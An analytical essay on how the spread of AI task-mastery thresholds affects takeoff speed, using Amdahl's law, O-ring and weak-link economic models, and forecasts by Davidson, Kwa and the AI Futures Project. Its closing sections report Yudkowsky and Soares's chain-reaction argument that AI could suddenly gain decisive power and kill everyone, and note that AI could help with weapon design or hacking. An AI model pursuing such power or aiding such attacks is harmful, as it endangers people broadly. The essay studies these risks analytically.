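
The effects of AI follow the share of tasks it can do only when each task is useful by itself. When a result requires every task, the tasks left to people limit how quickly it can be achieved, so the effects start small and grow fastest as AI takes over the last few tasks. A wide spread in the thresholds at which AI masters tasks still smooths the effects in that case, but the spread among the hardest tasks matters most. A wide spread does not protect against a danger that depends on one particular task.

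### Separate tasks and chains of tasks

Suppose an office has to answer 100 unrelated letters. If AI can answer 50 of them, half the work is done, and each further letter is worth as much as the one before. Now suppose that developing a product takes 100 steps of one day each, and that every step has to wait for the previous one. If AI does half the steps in no time, the product is ready in 50 days instead of 100. More generally, if AI takes over a share $f$ of the original working time and does that part $s$ times as fast as people, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

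$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work AI does | Letters answered | Speed of the chain if AI takes no time | Speed of the chain if AI is ten times as fast as people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50 | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 90 | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 99 | 100 times | 9.2 times |

If AI takes no time, raising the share of steps it does from 50% to 51% makes the chain 2% faster, while going from 98% to 99% doubles its speed. The last column shows that AI's speed limits the gain. An AI that works ten times as fast as people cannot make the chain more than ten times as fast, even if it does every step.

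The spread of thresholds still affects how smoothly speed rises. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with a spread of two orders of magnitude, each release adds half an order of magnitude, and AI does its steps instantly. The release that raises AI's share of the steps from 84% to 89% then raises speed from 6.3 to 9.5 times the original. If the spread were half an order of magnitude instead, the three releases after AI could do half the steps would raise speed from 2 times the original to 6, then 44, then 741.

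### People filling the gaps

In a written conversation with Yudkowsky in late 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that AI's impact would have many sudden thresholds, since people would keep doing whatever work AI still couldn't do. If AI can do 5 of the 100 tasks an industry requires, people do the other 95. Later AI does 15 and people do 85, and the industry never passes abruptly from people to machines. Ngo thought that culture had changed humanity so suddenly because nobody else was there to do what our ancestors couldn't yet do, and that they would have developed more gradually if they could have learned culture from another intelligent species.

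But people who fill gaps can also slow the process down. Suppose AI writes a program in an hour and a manager takes 24 hours to approve it, for a total of 25 hours. A model that writes ten times as fast cuts the total only to 24.1 hours. If the company later lets AI approve the program instantly, the total falls to six minutes, a speedup of about 240 times. The faster writing had little effect on the total until the company removed the manager's delay.

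Yudkowsky agreed with part of Ngo's argument but drew a less reassuring conclusion. He expected AI to have little effect on economic output until it was powerful enough to bypass the human economy. Before then, companies would add one AI skill to an otherwise human business, take the profit and attempt nothing more ambitious. He also expected law and regulation to hold back output, which he thought could already double if the law let people build houses and hire freely. Early AI might turn that potential doubling into a potential quadrupling, but the legal limits would remain.

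If Yudkowsky is right, slow economic growth is only weak evidence that AI is far from being able to do without people. Christiano defines a slow takeoff by world output, but *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* disputes that choice of measure.

Ngo's argument could still hold despite the manager example if companies remove their last human steps at different times. An advertising agency might stop requiring human approval years before a hospital does. The economy as a whole would then speed up gradually, even though each process sped up suddenly. This is the same reasoning as the threshold-spread argument, applied to whole processes instead of tasks.

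### Whole jobs bunch more than tasks

However, the thresholds of whole jobs are likely to be closer together than those of single tasks, because AI can do a job alone only when it can do the hardest part. Suppose each job consists of 100 tasks whose thresholds are independent draws from a bell curve with a spread of two orders of magnitude. Almost every job then includes a few very hard tasks, and the hardest task is about as hard in one job as in another, so the spread for whole jobs is only about 0.86 orders. One release could add up to 24% of jobs to those AI can do alone, even though no release adds more than 10% of tasks.

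Real jobs vary more than this. Some consist mostly of easy tasks and others mostly of hard ones, which spreads their thresholds out again. But because a job is fully automated only when AI can do every task in it, full automation still tends to come later than the automation of individual tasks, and within a narrower range of ability.

In the O-ring model, a standard economic model of work, every part has to go well. Michael Kremer named it in 1993 after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains that the model multiplies the qualities of the tasks instead of adding them. If ten tasks each have a quality of 0.9, the result is worth 0.35, and raising them all to 0.95 brings it to 0.60. Improving one task therefore makes it more valuable to improve the others. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes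 a 2015 passage in which the economist David Autor applied this to automation, arguing that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the steps left to people become more valuable.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands some tasks to a machine has more time for the rest. A firm may therefore automate several tasks at once, even if the machines improve smoothly. Suppose a worker divides the day equally among four tasks, the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. Call the original quality of each task 1, so that output is also 1. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality, the other three each get a third more time, and output rises to (4/3)³, or about 2.4. If machines take over two tasks, the other two each get twice as much time, and output rises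 to 4.

Now suppose each machine costs 1.4 units of output to rent. One machine adds only 1.37, less than its cost, but two machines add 3 and cost 2.8. The firm will therefore automate either no tasks or two. The example exaggerates the effect, since few people do a task twice as well by spending twice as long on it.

The need to check AI's work can also lead firms to automate several steps together. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. AI can do several steps in a row, with a person checking only the final result. For example, an AI system might fetch data, analyse it and draft a report, and a data scientist would check only the report.

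Suppose two neighbouring steps take a person 30 minutes each. Checking AI's work takes 20 minutes whether it did one step or both, and AI has to start again whenever the check fails. If AI succeeds at each step with probability $q$, getting one step right takes $20/q$ minutes of checking on average, and getting both right takes $20/q^2$. AI therefore saves time on a single step only when $q$ is above 67%, but it saves time on both together when $q$ is above 58%. As AI improves past 58%, a firm switches from giving it neither step to giving it both. The total time doesn't jump at the switch, because both steps together take 60 minutes with or without AI at that point. It then falls smoothly, reaching 41 minutes when $q$ is 70%.

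Demirer and colleagues found, in data on occupations and business processes, that the steps AI performs tend to be next to each other. When they compared similar steps across workflows, AI was more likely to do the ones whose neighbours it also did. Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, firms gave AI less of the work when those steps were scattered. These findings support the idea that steps depend on their neighbours, but they don't show firms reorganizing suddenly as AI improves. For occupations, they also had to use a language model to put the tasks in order, though the results were similar for business processes that practitioners had put in order.

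A reader commenting on *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* suggested that a worker could become more and more valuable as tasks are automated, until the job suddenly disappears. A firm gains little from automating one of a job's 20 tasks if it still has to employ someone for the other 19. But once other firms have developed ways to automate 19 of the tasks, automating the last one removes the whole job.

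### Weak links in a whole economy

Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate how much weak links would limit the gains from AI. Their answer depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily a surplus of one task's output makes up for a shortage of another's. If the elasticity is 1 or more, unlimited output of any one task makes total output unlimited. Below 1, every task is essential. If AI did tasks that account for a share $s$ of the economy with unlimited productivity, total output would be multiplied by

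$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}$$

where ε is the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3. Unlimited productivity in a third of the economy, which is roughly half of everything people are paid to do, would then raise output by only about 18%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as for a chain in which AI takes no time, and the gain is 50%. With 0.75, output more than triples. For 95% of the economy, the multiple is 3.6 with an elasticity of 0.3 and 20 with an elasticity of 0.5.

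The 18% figure is probably too low for the long run, because the calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed. Workers whose tasks AI had taken over could move to those other tasks and raise output there.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. In one version, machines' productivity at a given task keeps growing 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, as it has across American business. Incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

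In the slower version, the economy follows nearly the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually automate every task or never manage the last 3%. We might therefore learn almost nothing about the hardest tasks from economic growth in the near future, although whether growth eventually explodes or fades depends on them.

These dates shouldn't carry much weight, since Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary and base both versions on earlier machines. The general point about weak links seems sounder, but it applies only while AI remains unable to do some essential tasks. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), economists expect much less growth from AI than its developers do, largely because economists see these weak links as a serious constraint.

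### From threshold spread to a number of years

Models of AI takeoff estimate how long AI will take to cross the spread of task thresholds by dividing the size of that spread by the rate of progress. Davidson's best guess is that four orders of magnitude separate AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that can do 100%, so progress of half an order of magnitude a year would take eight years. A more detailed simulation of human investment gives about 12 years, or about five if AI speeds up the research.

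The median across all the simulations is about three years, for two reasons. If AGI is easy to build, the distance can't be very large, so the median distance is only about 3.3 orders of magnitude. AI research may also be easier to automate than other work, which would speed up progress early on.

To run the simulation, Davidson also had to decide how to distribute the thresholds between these points. The model's code divides the distance from 20% to 100% into seven equal units, three for the tasks from 20% to 50% and four for those from 50% to 100%. The tasks below 20% take another three and a half of these units.

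| Range of cognitive tasks | Orders of magnitude of effective compute | Average gain from a release that adds half an order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 20% | 2.0 | 5 percentage points |
| 20% to 50% | 1.7 | 9 percentage points |
| 50% to 100% | 2.3 | 11 percentage points |

No single release adds a large share of tasks, but the final 5% go quickly because this distribution has no long tail of especially hard tasks. They take only about 0.23 orders of magnitude, or less than six months at half an order of magnitude a year. If the tasks form a chain and AI does its share in no time, the chain goes from 20 times its original speed to unlimited speed in those months. A bell curve with the same overall spread would put the hardest tasks much further apart, so the final 5% would take longer.

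Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, list reasons to expect a narrow or a wide gap. One reason to expect a narrow gap is that brain size has a large effect on intelligence in people and animals, which suggests that a modest increase in computation could make AI much more capable. Another is that automating just 20% of a job is hard in practice, so the first 20% may require AI that can already do almost everything. The reasons to expect a wide gap are that the economy contains a huge variety of tasks, that AI suits some of them much better than others, and that some kinds of AI cost far more to train. The gap also depends on how near AGI is, because it can't be larger than the distance still to go.

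The comparison with brains seems weaker than the argument from variety because it treats intelligence as a single quantity. Even if brain size greatly affected that quantity, AI could still be far better suited to bookkeeping than to plumbing.

A critic objects that the model's code ties the easiest tasks to the hardest. Suppose new evidence shows that the last tasks need a thousand times more computation than Davidson assumed, while the threshold for the first 20% stays the same. The gap between the two widens from four orders of magnitude to seven. The code divides this gap into seven units, so each unit becomes larger. It uses the same units below 20%, so the threshold for the first 5% of tasks falls by a factor of about 12. The model assumes that investment takes off once AI can automate 6% of tasks, so raising the estimate for the hardest tasks makes the takeoff happen about two and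 a half years earlier.

The critic rewrote the distribution so that the early thresholds did not move. Going from 20% to 100% then took 11 years instead of about 8.6. The length of a takeoff therefore depends on the shape of the distribution as well as the size of the gap, and there is little evidence for that shape. This doesn't show that Davidson's best guess is wrong, since the two distributions nearly agree when the gap is four orders of magnitude.

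### The hardest few percent

A comparison of two models of AI research shows how much can depend on the end of the curve. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass the best people at nearly all cognitive work. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, replaces its 33 parameters with eight. In Kwa's version, the share of research tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve against the logarithm of effective compute. If $E$ is effective compute and $E_{1/2}$ is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, then

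$$f = \frac{1}{1 + (E_{1/2}/E)^{v}}, \qquad \frac{1}{1-f} = 1 + \left(\frac{E}{E_{1/2}}\right)^{v}$$

The second expression is how much more work people get done when they concentrate on the remaining tasks. It never jumps. Well past the halfway point, each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies it by about $10^v$. Kwa's range for $v$ implies a threshold spread of between 1.2 and 3.3 orders of magnitude, and the multiple falls from 4.6 at the narrowest spread to 1.7 at the widest. These figures are educated guesses, based partly on asking around.

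Research needs computation for experiments as well as people's labour, so making that labour more productive speeds up research by a smaller factor. With the values Kwa considers plausible, making labour 100 times as productive would speed up research by a factor of only about 1.6 to 5 if the amount of computation stayed the same.

In the AI Futures Project's model, the S-curve for coding heads toward 105% instead of 100%, so AI reaches full automation at a definite level of ability. Suppose the two curves have the same midpoint and slope. They are then never more than five percentage points apart. Yet at the level where the AI Futures Project's curve reaches 100%, Kwa's is at 95%, and people are still doing the last 5% of the work. By Amdahl's law, the chain is 21 times as fast under Kwa's curve, while under the other curve only AI's own speed limits it. Nobody could tell these curves apart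 from today's tests. (The AI Futures Project's model doesn't give an unlimited speed-up either, because it assumes AI works at a finite speed and that some tasks can partly make up for others.)

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, draw the same distinction for the whole economy. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that the amount machines can handle rises exponentially. In one scenario, task complexity has no upper limit, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Output and wages then keep growing at about the pace of the past century. The hardest tasks in Kwa's model become rarer in the same way, though AI gets through them much faster.

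In two other scenarios, the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit because the brain's computing power is finite. Machines can do every task after 20 years in one and after five in the other. Output grows about ten times as fast as in the first scenario, but wages collapse.

Wages can fall sharply even before machines can do everything. While labour is scarce, automation can raise wages by making the economy more productive. But past a certain level of automation, there are so many workers for the remaining tasks that they compete directly with machines, and wages drop to the cost of using a machine for the same work. In a fourth scenario, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of hard tasks. Wages collapse, then recover once businesses have built enough machines and other capital to make labour scarce again. The share of tasks machines can do doesn't fall in any of these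 scenarios, so wages can reverse direction while total capability keeps rising.

### When one task matters more than the total

All these models weight each task by its share of the work, but a single dangerous ability could matter more than thousands of ordinary ones. If designing a certain weapon makes up a millionth of all work by value, an AI that learns to do it adds a ten-thousandth of a percentage point to the share of work AI can do.

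A wide spread of thresholds makes the next release less likely to cross the dangerous task's threshold, but the crossing would be just as sudden when it came. If we know only that this threshold comes from the same distribution as the rest, the chance that one release crosses it equals the share of tasks that the release adds. With a spread of two orders of magnitude, that share is at most about 10%.

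Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related case in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases fewer than one new neutron on average and runs away if each releases more than one. Adding a little more uranium moves this average, $k$, smoothly past one. Below that point, a single neutron leads to $1/(1-k)$ neutrons in all, the same expression as for the chain of tasks. The total is 2 when $k$ is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.99, and it has no limit once $k$ reaches 1.

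They think AI may have similar thresholds, perhaps when it can build smarter AI, or when long-term memory or some other missing piece becomes good enough. They admit that nobody knows where those thresholds are. Their main conclusion, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, requires only that AI keep improving until it surpasses people at predicting and steering the world, whether or not it improves in a sudden jump. A jump matters to them because it would leave less time to respond.

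The main reply is that feats this dangerous require many skills. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, the previous part of Ngo and Yudkowsky's 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky said he could accept that AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends. He considered designing tiny machines that protein-based factories could build a different order of problem, one with a path to decisive power, and he didn't expect AI to do it before then.

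Yudkowsky himself said that science works only when all the pieces are available. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, could supply only a small part of what such machines would require, and it couldn't invent the concepts the rest of the work depends on. If a dangerous feat needs many skills, AI can't do it until it has mastered the hardest one, so it will probably master many easier tasks first. Developers could then watch for the separate skills before AI can combine them.

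But needing many skills delays the feat without making its arrival gradual, because the feat becomes possible as soon as the last skill is good enough. Yudkowsky also thought that an AI able to do such deep work in unfamiliar fields would be hard to keep narrow, since it would notice that people exist. Ngo expected people to find ever cleverer ways to use narrow systems. He said that thinking through the steps made him more sympathetic to a sharp jump, but made him expect general AI to take longer.

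People with harmful aims can also do the tasks that AI can't. A criminal who can already obtain materials and run a laboratory might need AI only for the design. The danger would then begin when AI became good enough at design, long before it could do the whole project alone.

Weak links limit AI's benefits more than they limit its harms. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, breaking one link can do great damage. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Suppose an attacker can try 100 independent targets and has a 1% chance of breaking into each. The chance of at least one success is 63%, and it rises to 87% if AI doubles the chance for each target. By contrast, a builder whose project has 100 essential steps, each with a 99% chance of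 success, would finish it only 37% of the time.
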